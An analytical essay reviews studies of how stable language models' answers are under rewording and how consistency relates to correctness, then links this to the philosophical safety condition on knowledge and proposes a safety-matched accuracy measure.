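The IMDB results are a reason to keep measuring stability even on easy tasks. The models were 95% to 97% accurate, yet they changed their answer on 6% to 19% of the reviews. Since there are only two answers, they must have misjudged each of those reviews at least once. Some of the changes may be due to sampling, because the temperature was never zero and the experiment didn't include reruns of identical prompts as a control.

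As further evidence, the paper cites ToRR, an older benchmark of questions about tables, where average accuracy and robustness correlated at 0.91 across datasets. ToRR measures robustness by how little an item's score varies, so a model that always fails an item is perfectly robust on it. On FinQA, which asks for calculations from financial tables, Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest accuracy of 14 models (4%) and the highest robustness (63%). Across these models, the correlation between accuracy and robustness is about −0.1, but it rises to 0.6 without Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy therefore seems to predict fairly well which tasks models will be stable on, but it is much worse at predicting which of two similar models is more stable.

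### Do larger models lose more?

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) reach a conclusion that seems to conflict with this. They tested 23 models, the largest with about 235 billion parameters, on MMLU, SQuAD (finding an answer in a passage) and AMEGA (open questions about clinical cases). They had Llama-3.3-70B rewrite every item twice, once using synonyms and once rearranging sentences, for example from active to passive. On MMLU, synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average and rearrangement by 1.6.

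Larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU when synonyms replaced the original words, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss. They lost less on SQuAD and AMEGA, where the correlations were −0.47 and −0.67. Kostić and colleagues conclude that larger models aren't reliably more robust.

The MMLU correlation is weak evidence that larger models are more fragile, because the smallest models had little accuracy above chance to lose. Llama-3.2-1B scored 25.7% on the original questions, where guessing would give about 25%, and it lost only 0.9 points. A fairer comparison would divide each model's loss by how far its original accuracy exceeded 25%.

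| Model | Original accuracy on MMLU | Loss with synonyms (points) | Loss as a share of accuracy above 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 38.8% | 2.7 | 20% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 57.2% | 5.7 | 18% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 76.5% | 9.5 | 18% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 58.0% | 7.0 | 21% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62.8% | 8.1 | 21% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 80.4% | 9.3 | 17% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0% | 9.7 | 24% |
| Qwen3 30B | 77.2% | 8.4 | 16% |
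| Qwen3 235B | 85.5% | 9.4 | 16% |

On this measure, the larger Llama and Qwen models are slightly more robust than the smaller ones, and size makes little difference for Gemma. These results remove most of the conflict with the findings of Ashury-Tahan and colleagues.

Some of the loss probably comes from questions that were damaged in rewriting. In the paper's example, the correct option "Hierarchy of needs", a psychological theory, became "Ladder of necessities", although the prompt had asked Llama to keep technical terms. The paper describes no human check of the rewrites. Only models that could answer the original question can lose a correct answer when it is damaged, so this fault would also make the loss larger for more capable models. Rearranging a sentence keeps its terms intact, which may be why it caused a much smaller loss.

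Results from *MGSM-Pro* (2026), a multilingual set of arithmetic problems, are also mixed. Newer and more capable models are more robust when the names and numbers in a problem change, but size alone has no consistent effect. Larger Gemma models lost more accuracy than smaller ones, while the larger GPT-OSS model lost less. However, changing the numbers usually changes the correct answer, so this tests whether a model can repeat a method, not whether it keeps an answer.

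### Size and reasoning in one model family

Comparing models from one family removes some of the other differences between them. Faghih and colleagues ran their paraphrase tests on six sizes of Qwen-3, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Averaged over their four benchmarks, larger models were more accurate and had lower mismatch rates, and reasoning improved both, though the benchmarks differ considerably.

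| Qwen-3 size | TruthfulQA accuracy, without and with reasoning | TruthfulQA retention, without and with | SimpleQA mismatch rate, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 20.4%, 21.3% | 42%, 42% | 9.1%, 28.4% |
| 1.7B | 16.9%, 53.1% | 41%, 64% | 21.8%, 13.7% |
| 4B | 35.7%, 67.5% | 47%, 72% | 20.3%, 18.8% |
| 8B | 47.4%, 72.9% | 67%, 84% | 16.3%, 20.2% |
| 14B | 62.6%, 76.1% | 66%, 85% | 16.3%, 19.2% |
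| 32B | 65.2%, 81.8% | 68%, 85% | 15.0%, 20.5% |

Without reasoning, accuracy on TruthfulQA rose by 18 points between the 8B and 32B models, but the retention rate stayed at about two thirds, so about the same proportion of correct answers were fragile in both models. Reasoning raised both accuracy and retention at every size except the smallest. The size of that improvement is uncertain because the reasoning scores cover only 226 to 293 questions, compared with 343 to 388 without reasoning.

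On SimpleQA, reasoning made the 8B, 14B and 32B models less stable and no more accurate. The 32B model, for example, scored 4.2% without reasoning and 3.8% with it. Thinking for longer can help a model avoid a popular misconception, but it can't supply an obscure date the model never learned. The pattern supports Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' claim that stability is tied to competence at a particular task.

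A model can also look stable because it rarely attempts an answer. Llama-3.1 8B abstained on 95.9% of SimpleQA questions and had a mismatch rate of 2.6%, far below GPT-4.1's 13.9%. The 0.6B Qwen model without reasoning also had a low rate because it abstained on 90.3%.

The results for GPT-4o suggest that stability can be a sign of a correct answer on one benchmark and of an incorrect one on another. On TruthfulQA, the label on its answer varied between wordings for 28.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly and 51.2% of the rest. On SimpleQA, the corresponding figures were 60.4% and 40.8%. These figures compare labels instead of answers, so a model that gives a different wrong date each time counts as perfectly stable. To find out whether a repeated answer is likely to be true, the answers themselves must be compared.

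### How often are consistent answers wrong?

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) made this comparison for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, using 200 questions drawn from each of four financial datasets. Three are multiple-choice: levels 1 and 2 of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exams, and the Chartered Market Technician (CMT) exam. The fourth is FinQA, where the model writes a numerical answer.

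The researchers changed the questions in ten ways, including paraphrasing them, reordering the options, translating them, rewording the wrong options, and adding relevant or distracting text. One of these changes, negation, reverses the question and so changes the correct answer. For each kind of change, one model wrote three variants and another checked them. An observation consists of the tested model's answers to the original question and its three variants. Six combinations of tested, writing and checking models produced 23,170 observations. The researchers classed an observation as consistent if it scored at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

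| | Consistent | Inconsistent | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 19,579 (84.5%) | 1,577 (6.8%) | 21,156 |
| Wrong | 1,213 (5.2%) | 801 (3.5%) | 2,014 |
| Error rate | 5.8% | 33.7% | 8.7% |

In this table, consistent answers had an error rate of 6%, compared with 34% for inconsistent ones. Consistent answers still accounted for 60% of all errors because they made up nearly 90% of the observations. If consistency were unrelated to correctness, they would have accounted for about 90% of the errors, so the lower share suggests that consistency carries information about correctness. Keeping only the consistent answers would cut the error rate by a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%.

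Of the 21,156 correct observations, 1,577 (7.5%) were inconsistent, and an accuracy score would not reveal their fragility. Inconsistency is stronger evidence that an answer is wrong than consistency is that it is right. Wrong observations were 5.3 times as likely as correct ones to be inconsistent (39.8% against 7.5%), while correct observations were about 1.5 times as likely as wrong ones to be consistent (92.5% against 60.2%).

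The consequences depend on how often the model is right to begin with, because

odds of being correct given consistency = original odds × 1.54

In this test, the odds that an answer was correct were about 10.5 to 1 overall and about 16 to 1 for consistent answers. If consistency raised the odds by the same ratio in a subject where the model got only half the questions right, the odds for consistent answers would be 1.54 to 1, and 39% of them would still be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that 48% of a leading model's GPQA answers with an agreement score of at least 0.8 were wrong. It also found a positive but weak rank correlation between agreement and correctness, which ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 and was weakest for that model.

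### Why the threshold made little difference

Zhang and colleagues argue that their result doesn't depend on the threshold of 0.8. As they raised the threshold from 0.5 to 1, the share of observations that were consistent and wrong fell only from 7.2% to 5.05%, and it barely changed from 0.6 upwards. They take this as evidence that the errors are a structural property of the models.

Most of the flatness follows from the scoring formula. For multiple-choice questions, consistency is 1 − *H*/log *n*, where *H* is the entropy of the answers and *n* is the number of answers, here four. Only five scores are possible:

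| How the four answers divide | Consistency score |
|---|---|
| All the same | 1 |
| Three and one | 0.59 |
| Two and two | 0.50 |
| Two, one and one | 0.25 |
| All different | 0 |

No score lies between 0.6 and 1, so every threshold in that range requires all four answers to match and must give the same result. The small fall from 5.24% at 0.8 to 5.05% at 1 presumably comes from FinQA, whose free-form answers seem to be scored differently. Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 matters more, because it also admits three-to-one and two-to-two splits and raises the number of consistent errors by more than a third.

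The paper's claim about "answer collapse" has a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues report that the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant in 77.7% of the consistent errors, and they call this the central evidence that the errors are stable preferences instead of noise. But a multiple-choice observation can't reach 0.8 unless all its answers are identical. The three multiple-choice datasets contributed 942 consistent errors (248, 317 and 377), which is also the paper's count of errors with identical answers. So the 77.7% appears to be just the multiple-choice share of the 1,213 consistent errors. The remaining 271 all come from FinQA, where the program probably failed to recognise matching answers as identical.

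This also explains why collapse seemed to vary with the kind of change. It was 0% for distracting text and 100% for reordered options, relabelled options and reworded wrong options. None of those last three changes can apply to a free-form question. The percentages therefore reflect the mix of datasets and are not evidence that some changes produce more persistent errors than others.

The main finding still holds on the multiple-choice questions alone, where 942 of 1,687 errors (56%) had the same wrong answer all four times. The share was 48% for CFA level 1, 58% for level 2 and 60% for CMT. FinQA's 83% is not comparable because FinQA is scored differently.

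The precision of these figures is harder to judge. The 23,170 observations come from 800 questions, so each question appears about 29 times, and a model that misunderstands a question can get it wrong under every kind of change. If wrong answers are repeated as often as answers in general, the 2,014 errors represent only about 140 distinct wrong answers out of a possible 1,600 (two models on 800 questions). The paper's significance test treats all the observations as independent, although errors cluster within questions.

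### Errors that survive repetition

Before this study, *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined errors that a model repeats when it answers the same prompt several times, which tests stability under repetition rather than rewording. The paper calls an error self-consistent if the model's greedy answer is wrong and 15 more answers, sampled at a temperature of 0.5, all have the same meaning as the greedy one.

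In nine Qwen and Llama models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, tested on science and trivia questions, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew. The number of self-consistent errors, where a model repeats the same wrong answer across samples, stayed about the same or rose slightly, so these errors made up a growing share of the mistakes. Larger models are therefore more consistent partly because they repeat their wrong answers more consistently, and checking whether a model's answer changes between samples will catch a smaller proportion of a larger model's mistakes.

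Tan and colleagues then compared several error-detection methods by AUROC, the chance that a method gives a random wrong answer a higher error score than a random correct one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary, scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

The second range looks alarming, but it follows largely from the definition. Self-consistent errors are by selection the ones on which the samples agree, so their semantic entropy is close to zero and no correct answer can have a lower value. If all the errors have zero entropy and ties count as half, then

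AUROC = ½ × share of correct answers that also have zero entropy

which can't exceed 0.5. Scores slightly above that are possible because the detector draws new samples, which don't always agree.

The other detectors provide better evidence because they don't measure agreement. Asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.67 to 0.85 on errors that varied, but 0.53 to 0.75 on self-consistent ones. A probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal state to recognise wrong answers, did better on self-consistent errors, at 0.75 to 0.86. Adding a second probe, trained on another model's internal state as it processed the same answer, raised the scores to between 0.81 and 0.93. But the probes need questions with known answers for training, and they did worse when trained on one dataset and tested on the other.

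A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one in 9.6% of cases. The overlap seems to be much larger for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Zhang and colleagues found that both were consistently wrong on 159 of 4,264 shared cases, compared with the 45 expected if their errors were independent.

The expected number, 45, appears to count all shared errors, consistent or not. Each model was consistently wrong about 5% of the time, so if their errors were independent, they would share only about 12 consistent errors. The expected 45 corresponds to the 282 cases that both models got wrong, which are about two thirds of each model's errors.

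It is unrealistic to expect the two models' errors to be independent, since some questions are harder than others for every model. A mistake in the answer key would also make two good models both look consistently wrong. Whatever the cause, checking whether the two models agreed would have missed many of the answers that the key marked wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* likewise reports that confident errors often recur across providers, although it describes that check as exploratory.

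### Using agreement without an answer key

Agreement can prove that a model has made errors even when nobody knows the correct answers. If a question has one correct answer and the model gives two different ones, at least one is wrong. More generally, the model can't be right more often than it gives its most frequent answer, so

mean variant accuracy ≤ average mode share

The Llama model that judged pairs of responses in both orders was consistent on 25.2% of MT-Bench pairs, so the limit on its accuracy is 25.2 + 74.8/2 = 62.6%. Its actual accuracy was just below that, at 59.6%. On JudgeBench the limit is 67.4%, but its accuracy was 35.0%, so a high limit does not mean that a model is accurate.

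Agreement can also help people decide which answers to check first. In Zhang and colleagues' data, checking the inconsistent 10% of observations would have uncovered 40% of the errors, about four times as many as checking a random 10%. Asking the model again or taking a majority vote can correct some of these errors, but neither can correct an error that the model repeats every time.

To estimate how many consistent answers are wrong, someone has to check a sample of them for correctness. Zhang and colleagues recommend doing this before relying on agreement in a new field. If the error rate is near 6%, estimating it to within two percentage points with 95% confidence requires checking about 525 consistent answers, each to a different question.

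## What does the safety condition on knowledge require?

In 1948, Bertrand Russell pointed out that a stopped clock can give someone a true belief about the time without giving them knowledge. Bogardus (2012), in *Knowledge Under Threat*, retells the case with Russell looking at the clock. One morning it reads 8:22, so Russell believes it is 8:22. He is right, but only because the clock stopped at 8:22 the evening before. He has a reason for his belief, since clocks usually show the right time, yet most people judge that he doesn't know the time.

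In 1963, Edmund Gettier described further cases of justified true belief that did not seem to be knowledge, and philosophers began looking for a condition that would rule out being right by luck. The safety condition requires that the person could not easily have been wrong. If Russell had looked a minute earlier or later, he would still have believed that it was 8:22, and been wrong. Duncan Pritchard's *In defence of modest anti-luck epistemology* explains the hidden sheep case the same way. The man could easily have been looking at the same sheep-shaped object with no real sheep behind it.

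### How much error does safety allow?

Pritchard, Ernest Sosa and Timothy Williamson are the condition's leading defenders, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*. They state it in terms of close cases, or close possible worlds, which are ways things could easily have gone. In the table, *p* is the proposition the person believes.

| Formulation | What knowledge requires | False beliefs allowed in close cases |
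|---|---|---|
| Sosa (1999) | If the person were to believe *p*, *p* would be true | None |
| Williamson (2000) | The person could not easily have been wrong in a similar case | None |
| Pritchard (2005) | *p* is true in nearly all, if not all, close cases in which the person forms the belief in the same way | A few |
| Pritchard (2007) | *p* is true in most of those cases and in all the very close ones | A few, but none in the very close cases |

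On David Lewis's standard theory, "if A were so, B would be so" is true when B holds in the closest world where A does. The actual world is the closest world to itself, so every true belief would pass Sosa's test, including Russell's. To avoid this, Sosa follows Robert Nozick and requires *p* to be true in all the close cases where the person believes it by the same method. Sosa also says that the person would "not easily" believe *p* without its being true, which Bogardus suggests may require truth in only a large enough share of the closest cases.

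Safety requires that *p* would have been true if the person had believed it. It is the reverse of Nozick's earlier condition, sensitivity, which requires that the person would have given up the belief if *p* had been false.

Williamson counts a belief as safe only if the person isn't wrong in any similar case, which explains why people don't know facts too fine for their senses to detect. Suppose someone looks at a tree and correctly believes that it is 400 inches tall. Nobody can judge a tree's height to the inch by eye, so the same person could easily have believed this of a tree 401 inches tall, which makes the belief unsafe even though it is true.

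Pritchard allows some error because he bases his condition on an analysis of luck, which comes in degrees. A person is luckier when a sniper's bullet misses them by a centimetre than when it misses by a metre, because they came closer to death. Similarly, an error in a very close case rules out knowledge, but an error in a less close case need not.

3:16 AM's *John Hawthorne Maps Out Williamsonian Safety Conditions in Epistemology*, a summary of a talk by Hawthorne, discusses an example of Sosa's where the difference matters. Someone drops a rubbish bag down the chute of a tall building and believes it will soon be in the basement. The zero-tolerance versions imply that the person doesn't know this if the bag snags on the way in even one close case. Pritchard's version allows a few such cases as long as none is very close.

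Neither approach sets a maximum probability of error. Williamson (2009) describes safety in *Probability and Danger* as "modal, not probabilistic, in structure". The difference matters when someone combines many beliefs. If a person holds 100 independent beliefs, each with a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. But if each belief is true in every close case in which the person holds it, then a conclusion drawn from them that all 100 are true is also true in every close case. Pritchard's tolerance weakens this guarantee, because if each belief is false in a different 1% of the less close cases, the combined belief is false in all of those cases.

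### Closeness, method and missing beliefs

A close case can have a different past from the actual one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Sally, who sees red shoes on display under red lights. If the owner could easily have put out white shoes, which would have looked the same, Sally does not know that there are red shoes on display. The case with white shoes differs from the actual one before she walks in. If only cases with identical pasts counted as close, many true beliefs about the past would be trivially safe because the past could not vary.

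It is harder to say what makes a case close. Hawthorne considers several answers and finds a problem with each:

- If a case is close when it has some objective chance of happening, beliefs about the past are too easily safe, since the past is fixed and has a chance of 1. Beliefs about the future are hardly ever safe, because there is always a minute chance of some catastrophe.
- If closeness is ordinary danger, a person who optimistically believes that a lion will not attack has a safe belief when, unknown to them, the lion is glued to the ground.
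- If closeness is similarity, physics may allow worlds that are almost identical to ours in which bizarre things happen, such as the rubbish bag never reaching the basement.

Safety also depends on how the believer formed the belief. Suppose you see that someone is sitting. In a close case, they are standing where you can't see them, and a liar tells you they are sitting. You would then believe the same thing falsely, but this doesn't show that your eyesight was unreliable. Defenders of safety therefore count only false beliefs formed by the same method as the actual one.

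Anyone applying the safety condition has to decide how broadly to describe a method of forming beliefs, which philosophers call the generality problem. If "looking at a pencil" is one method at every distance, then a mistake about a pencil on the far side of a field counts against the belief that there is one on the desk in front of you. If the description is too narrow, the condition is trivially satisfied. In Russell's clock example, the method might be "reading this clock at 8:22", which never leads to error even though the clock has stopped.

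Williamson favours narrow descriptions of methods, which can include facts the person cannot detect. Believing that someone is married because they wear a wedding ring is one method if they reliably wear it and another if they don't, even if the rings look alike. Pritchard agrees that people need not know which method they are using. A person may think a belief rests on one method when it rests on another, and its safety depends on the method actually used.

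The condition concerns only cases in which the person holds the belief. For the zero-tolerance versions, its form is

in every close case, if the person believes *p* by the same method, *p* is true

so a case in which the person has no belief about *p* can't violate it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with someone who sees a car coming down the road and believes that a car is approaching. They could easily have turned to look at a squirrel and formed no belief about the car. That would have been a missed opportunity to know something, but it doesn't make the actual belief unsafe. A requirement to go on believing *p* in close cases where it is true is a separate condition, which Nozick called adherence.

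### Necessary truths

A necessary truth could not have been false. Nobody could have believed it falsely, so any belief in it meets the conditions in the table, however foolish the reason. Ball, in *Knowledge, Safety, and Questions*, gives the example of Crazy Mathematician, who thinks that a fair coin is an oracle. She decides to believe Fermat's Last Theorem if the coin lands heads and to reject it if the coin lands tails. It lands heads, so she believes the theorem. She clearly doesn't know that the theorem is true, but her belief counts as safe because the theorem is a necessary truth.

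The difficulty extends beyond mathematics. Schwarz points out in *Epistemic luck* that if a fact could not easily have been different, a true belief about it is automatically safe, even if the belief is true by luck.

Williamson looks beyond the proposition itself and asks whether the person could easily have believed a related falsehood. The same idea explains an example of ignorance in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which Pat draws cards from a hat and believes whatever is written on them. From the first card, Pat forms the true belief that oranges are fruits, and from the second, the false belief that America is a province of Australia. Pat does not know even that oranges are fruits, because although that belief could not easily have been false, the same method could easily have produced a false belief.

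Ball thinks that this answer is right but too vague, because it doesn't determine which propositions are related. He proposes that propositions are related if they answer the same question. In the simplest version of his proposal, a belief that *p* is safe if the person could not easily have had a false belief on the question of whether *p*. The mathematician's belief in Crazy Mathematician fails this test. If the coin had landed tails, as it easily could have, she would have believed that the theorem was false, which is a wrong answer to the same question.

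Broken Calculator, a case that Ball takes from Roland and Cogburn, is harder. Sam has a calculator that displays "prime" for every number. He picks a number at random, say 97, and believes it is prime because the calculator shows that it is. His belief is true, but he does not know that 97 is prime. Still, he could not easily have believed that it wasn't, because the calculator never displays any other answer. He therefore could not easily have been wrong about whether 97 is prime, so his belief passes Ball's test.

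The more ambitious of Ball's two replies is to choose a different question. "97 is prime" also partially answers "Which numbers are prime?", and Sam could easily have given a false answer to that. If he had picked 91, which is 7 × 13, he would have believed it was prime. On this version, a belief is safe if the person could not easily have believed a false answer to the question that is salient in the situation. Ball acknowledges that this leaves open which question is salient.

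The choice matters because a question can also be too broad. Someone who knows that 7 is prime might easily slip in a long calculation and conclude that 8,633, which is 89 × 97, is prime. Both beliefs answer "Which numbers are prime?", but the slip should not stop the person from knowing that 7 is prime. A safety theorist could exclude the slip by counting only errors made by the same method, so the wider question doesn't remove the need to say what the method is.

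His more modest reply is that safety is only necessary for knowledge, so a safe belief that isn't knowledge is no counterexample. He compares Sam with Crazy Jailbird, who is in a prison so secure that he couldn't easily be free tomorrow night. Jailbird tosses a coin to decide whether to believe that he will be freed tomorrow or later in the week. It lands tails, so he believes, correctly, that he will still be in prison tomorrow night. This belief is safe on the usual definition, but it isn't knowledge.

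Ball's proposal handles Jailbird better than he claims. If the coin had landed heads, Jailbird would have believed that he would be free by tomorrow night, a false answer to the same question. His belief is therefore unsafe on Ball's definition, as is Crazy Mathematician's. Of the three cases, only Sam's passes the simple version of the test, because his method gives the same answer whatever number he enters.

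### Why safety is no recipe

In a 2009 reply to Alvin Goldman, Williamson warns that a person with no idea of what knowledge is would often be unable to tell whether a belief was safe. To decide whether a possible error is close enough to matter, we may first have to decide whether the person knows. This circularity is deliberate, because Williamson aims to describe the structure of knowledge rather than define it in other terms.

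Bogardus explains that this makes Williamson's version immune to counterexamples. Suppose a critic describes someone who knows something but could easily have been wrong. If we agree that the person knows, then by Williamson's standard the possible error is not similar enough to exclude knowledge, and if we think it is similar enough, we will not agree that the person knows. Bogardus therefore leaves Williamson aside and argues only against accounts that describe closeness independently of knowledge.

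This immunity limits what safety can do. Safety can't settle a disputed case if the two sides already disagree about which cases are close. It also can't explain how we know that we are not brains in vats, receiving false experiences, if our reason for calling that possibility remote is that we know it isn't so. But a model can be useful without fitting every case, and 3:16 AM's *A Landscape of Tensions*, another summary of Hawthorne's talk, attributes to Williamson the view that safety is a model of knowledge, like the simplified models of economics, and not an exact analysis.

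Ball still thinks safety can be informative when it is clear which possibilities are close. If Jailbird could easily be paroled tomorrow morning, that would help explain why his belief about tomorrow night isn't knowledge. People can often agree about such possibilities before they agree about knowledge.

### Does knowledge need safety at all?

Several philosophers have described people who seem to know something even though they could easily have been wrong. Bogardus discusses three such cases:

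- In a case from Neta and Rohrbaugh (2004), someone drinks a glass of pure water and correctly believes that it is pure. The person standing nearby has just won the lottery. If she had lost, as she nearly did, she would have put a tasteless toxin in the glass.
- In a case from Comesaña (2005), Judy stands at a crossroads directing guests to a party down the left-hand road. If she sees Michael, she is to give him the same directions and then phone the host, who will move the party to a house down the right-hand road. A guest nearly comes disguised as Michael but decides against it, asks Judy, and gets correct directions.
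- In a case from Kelp (2009), Russell's enemy wants him to believe that it is 8:22 when he comes downstairs and looks at the grandfather clock. The enemy is ready to do whatever this takes, but only if Russell comes down at some other time. Russell happens to come down at 8:22 and reads a clock that is working perfectly.

One reply is that an error counts against safety only if it arises by the same method as the actual belief. Williamson treats drinking pure water and drinking water with an undetectable toxin in it as different bases for believing that the water is pure, so the error in the Neta and Rohrbaugh case doesn't count. The same reply would deal with Kelp's case by treating reading a clock that someone has tampered with as a different method from reading one that works.

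Another reply is that in all three cases the danger had passed before the person formed the belief. Bogardus, who himself rejects the safety condition, argues that the cases therefore fail as counterexamples to it. He compares the believer to someone who nearly fails to find a gas mask in a house filling with poison gas, but who can breathe safely once the mask is on. Similarly, once the neighbour has won the lottery, she is no longer a threat to the water, and once the guest has decided against the disguise, Judy's directions can be trusted.

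The reply from time is less convincing for Kelp's case. The usual explanation of why Russell doesn't know the time from a stopped clock is that he might have looked a minute earlier or later. In Kelp's case, coming downstairs a minute earlier or later would also have given him a false belief. Bogardus answers that Russell was safe once he had decided to come down at 8:22. But a defender of safety then has to explain why a small change in the time matters for the stopped clock and not for the grandfather clock. Citing the condition of the clock would explain the difference, but only by appealing to method.

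Bogardus then offers his own case, in which the danger is still present when the person forms the belief. The world's most accurate clock hangs in Smith's office. This morning, very improbably, someone has left a radioactive isotope near it. The isotope could decay at any moment, which would disrupt the clock's sensor and freeze the display at 8:22. Smith arrives between 8:20 and 8:25 every day. Today she comes in at 8:22, before the isotope has decayed, reads the clock and forms a true belief.

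Bogardus argues that Smith knows the time because she has read an excellent, working clock. But the isotope could easily have decayed already and frozen the display at 8:22, and she could easily have arrived at 8:23 and misread the time. If she knows the time even though she could easily have been wrong, knowledge doesn't require safety. Bogardus compares the clock to a bridge with Godzilla rampaging nearby. The bridge isn't safe to cross, but it is still sound, and a person can still use it to reach the other side.

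Some critics respond that Smith's belief is safe but not "safely safe". On this view, the clock is a safe source while it works, but it could easily have stopped being one. Bogardus replies that Smith's belief fails the tests set by Sosa, Pritchard and Hawthorne, because all three depend on whether she could easily have been misled, and the isotope means that she could. He adds that the closest cases in which she reads the clock contain the same clock and isotope, so if her belief is safe in the actual case, it must be safe in those cases too, and would therefore be safely safe.

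Safety theorists can give a better answer by appealing to method. If reading a working clock and reading a frozen clock are different methods, all the close errors come from the second method, and Smith's belief is safe. Russell's belief is still unsafe, because he actually reads a stopped clock, and the same method would have misled him a minute earlier.

But dividing methods this way creates a problem in another case. Suppose a traveller looks at the only real barn in a district full of barn façades. Many philosophers deny that the traveller knows it is a barn, and safety seems to explain why. If looking at a real barn and looking at a façade are different methods, the belief is safe, and safety no longer explains why the traveller lacks knowledge. Williamson can reply that errors made by a sufficiently similar method also count against safety. He then needs a reason to treat looking at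 a barn and looking at a façade as similar, but the two ways of reading clocks as different. The obvious reason is that Smith knows and the traveller doesn't, which brings back the circularity.

Piller (2019), in *Beware of Safety*, objects to the condition without relying on such cases. He argues that philosophers have confused a person being safe from error with a belief being safely true. We want our beliefs to fit the world, whatever it is like, and changing the world to match a belief doesn't achieve this. Someone who believes that a member of their department owns a Ford could guarantee that the belief is true by buying one, but they wouldn't find anything out that way. Similarly, the prison walls make Jailbird's belief about tomorrow night safe, on the usual definition, without making him any better at predicting it.

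Piller considers a person safe from error on a question if they are sensitive to the distinctions that matter to it, so that they would get the right answer whatever it was. Ball similarly tests a person's answers to a question instead of one proposition. Piller's standard also explains what is wrong with Sam's belief. Sam's calculator can't distinguish primes from other numbers, so it gives him no way to find out whether 97 is prime, even though it could not have led him to the wrong answer about 97.

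## Do answer-stability metrics measure safety?

A robust-accuracy test looks like a practical version of the safety condition. The evaluator changes a question slightly and checks whether the model answers incorrectly, which seems to show whether it could easily have been wrong. Vandenburgh (2023) applies the condition to machine learning in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, arguing that an algorithm is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct, and that this requires safe beliefs.

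His main example is a program that detects Covid from chest X-rays. Its positive and negative training images came from different collections, and it learned partly from irrelevant differences between the collections, such as the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. A correct diagnosis therefore depends partly on luck, because the program might have been wrong if the same patient had stood a little differently.

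Vandenburgh treats the person who relies on the program as the knower and the program's output as evidence, like a thermometer reading. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) examines the machine's own performance and treats a correct action with an incorrect explanation as a case of epistemic luck. Neither idea connects safety to a perturbation set, which would require matching each part of the safety condition to a part of the test.

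| Part of the safety condition | Counterpart in the test | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The believer | The language model | A model may not be the kind of thing that knows anything |
| The belief | Its answer to the original question | An answer may not express a belief |
| The method | The prompting set-up: model version, instructions, decoding and tools | A new wording may bring a different method into play |
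| Close cases | The variants | Some variants are remote, and many close cases are missing |
| A false belief in a close case | A wrong answer to a variant | The scorer may mark a true answer wrong |

Treating an answer as a belief is controversial. Fierro and colleagues define a model's belief as a proposition it gives high confidence compared with the alternatives, and a greedy answer may not meet that standard. If "Greek" has a probability of 0.42 and "English" 0.40, the model answers "Greek" without much confidence. That is closer to a guess, and they discuss the philosopher Crispin Sartwell's view that a guess is not a belief.

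An evaluator can avoid this dispute by following Vandenburgh and treating the user as the believer. Suppose a user asks the model a question and believes whatever it answers. The user's belief is unsafe if they could easily have worded the question in a way that produced a wrong answer. The variants are still the close cases, but the model need not have beliefs. The result applies only to users who accept answers without checking them, since looking an answer up elsewhere is a different method of forming a belief.

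### The fact stays the same

A perturbation set doesn't test versions of safety that concern a single proposition. GPT-5.4 named Liverpool as the runner-up in a Champions League group, then named Napoli after the researchers added pseudo-words. Those answers express different propositions. Liverpool did finish second, so the belief that it did is true in every variant. If only false beliefs in that same proposition count, the original answer is safe however often the model gives a different one.

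Ball's version of safety in *Knowledge, Safety, and Questions* counts any false answer to the same question, so "Napoli" counts against "Liverpool". This version best suits benchmark items because their correct answers never change.

Variants still cover only some of the close cases. A paraphrase test keeps the fact the same and checks whether the answer changes, but in Russell's example of the stopped clock, the time changes while the belief stays the same. Vandenburgh is mostly concerned with changes in the facts. If a program correctly identifies a gull against water, he suggests replacing the gull with a warbler, keeping the water, and checking whether the program still answers "gull".

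If a question comes with a passage that contains the answer, an evaluator can make a similar change by editing the fact in the passage. The model's answer should then change too. This doesn't work for facts the model learned in training. For those, the closest easy substitute is to ask the same kind of question about a similar subject for which the answer is different.

### Abstentions and safety-matched accuracy

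On Ball's version, an answer is safe only if every answer the model gives in a close case is correct. An abstention gives no answer, so it can't violate this condition, but strict accuracy still counts it as a failure.

To remove this mismatch, let *w*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the model answers variant *j* of item *i* wrongly, and 0 if it answers correctly or abstains. As before, *c*ᵢ₀ is 1 if the original answer is correct. Then

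safety-matched accuracy = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *c*ᵢ₀ minⱼ (1 − *w*ᵢⱼ)

This is the share of items that the model answers correctly in the original version and never answers wrongly in a variant. An item does not count toward the share if the model abstains on the original, because knowledge requires a true belief in the actual case. The table shows a hypothetical test of 100 items.

| Number of items | Original | Variants | Counts towards strict accuracy | Counts towards safety-matched accuracy |
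|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Correct | All correct | Yes | Yes |
| 15 | Correct | Some abstentions, none wrong | No | Yes |
| 10 | Correct | At least one wrong | No | No |
| 40 | Wrong or abstained | Any | No | No |

Strict accuracy is 35% and safety-matched accuracy is 50%. Of the 60 original correct answers, 58% are stable in the usual sense, but 83% never give way to a wrong answer. In general,

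strict ≤ safety-matched ≤ original

and the first two are equal if the model never abstains. Log-likelihood scoring always produces an answer, so it can't separate them.

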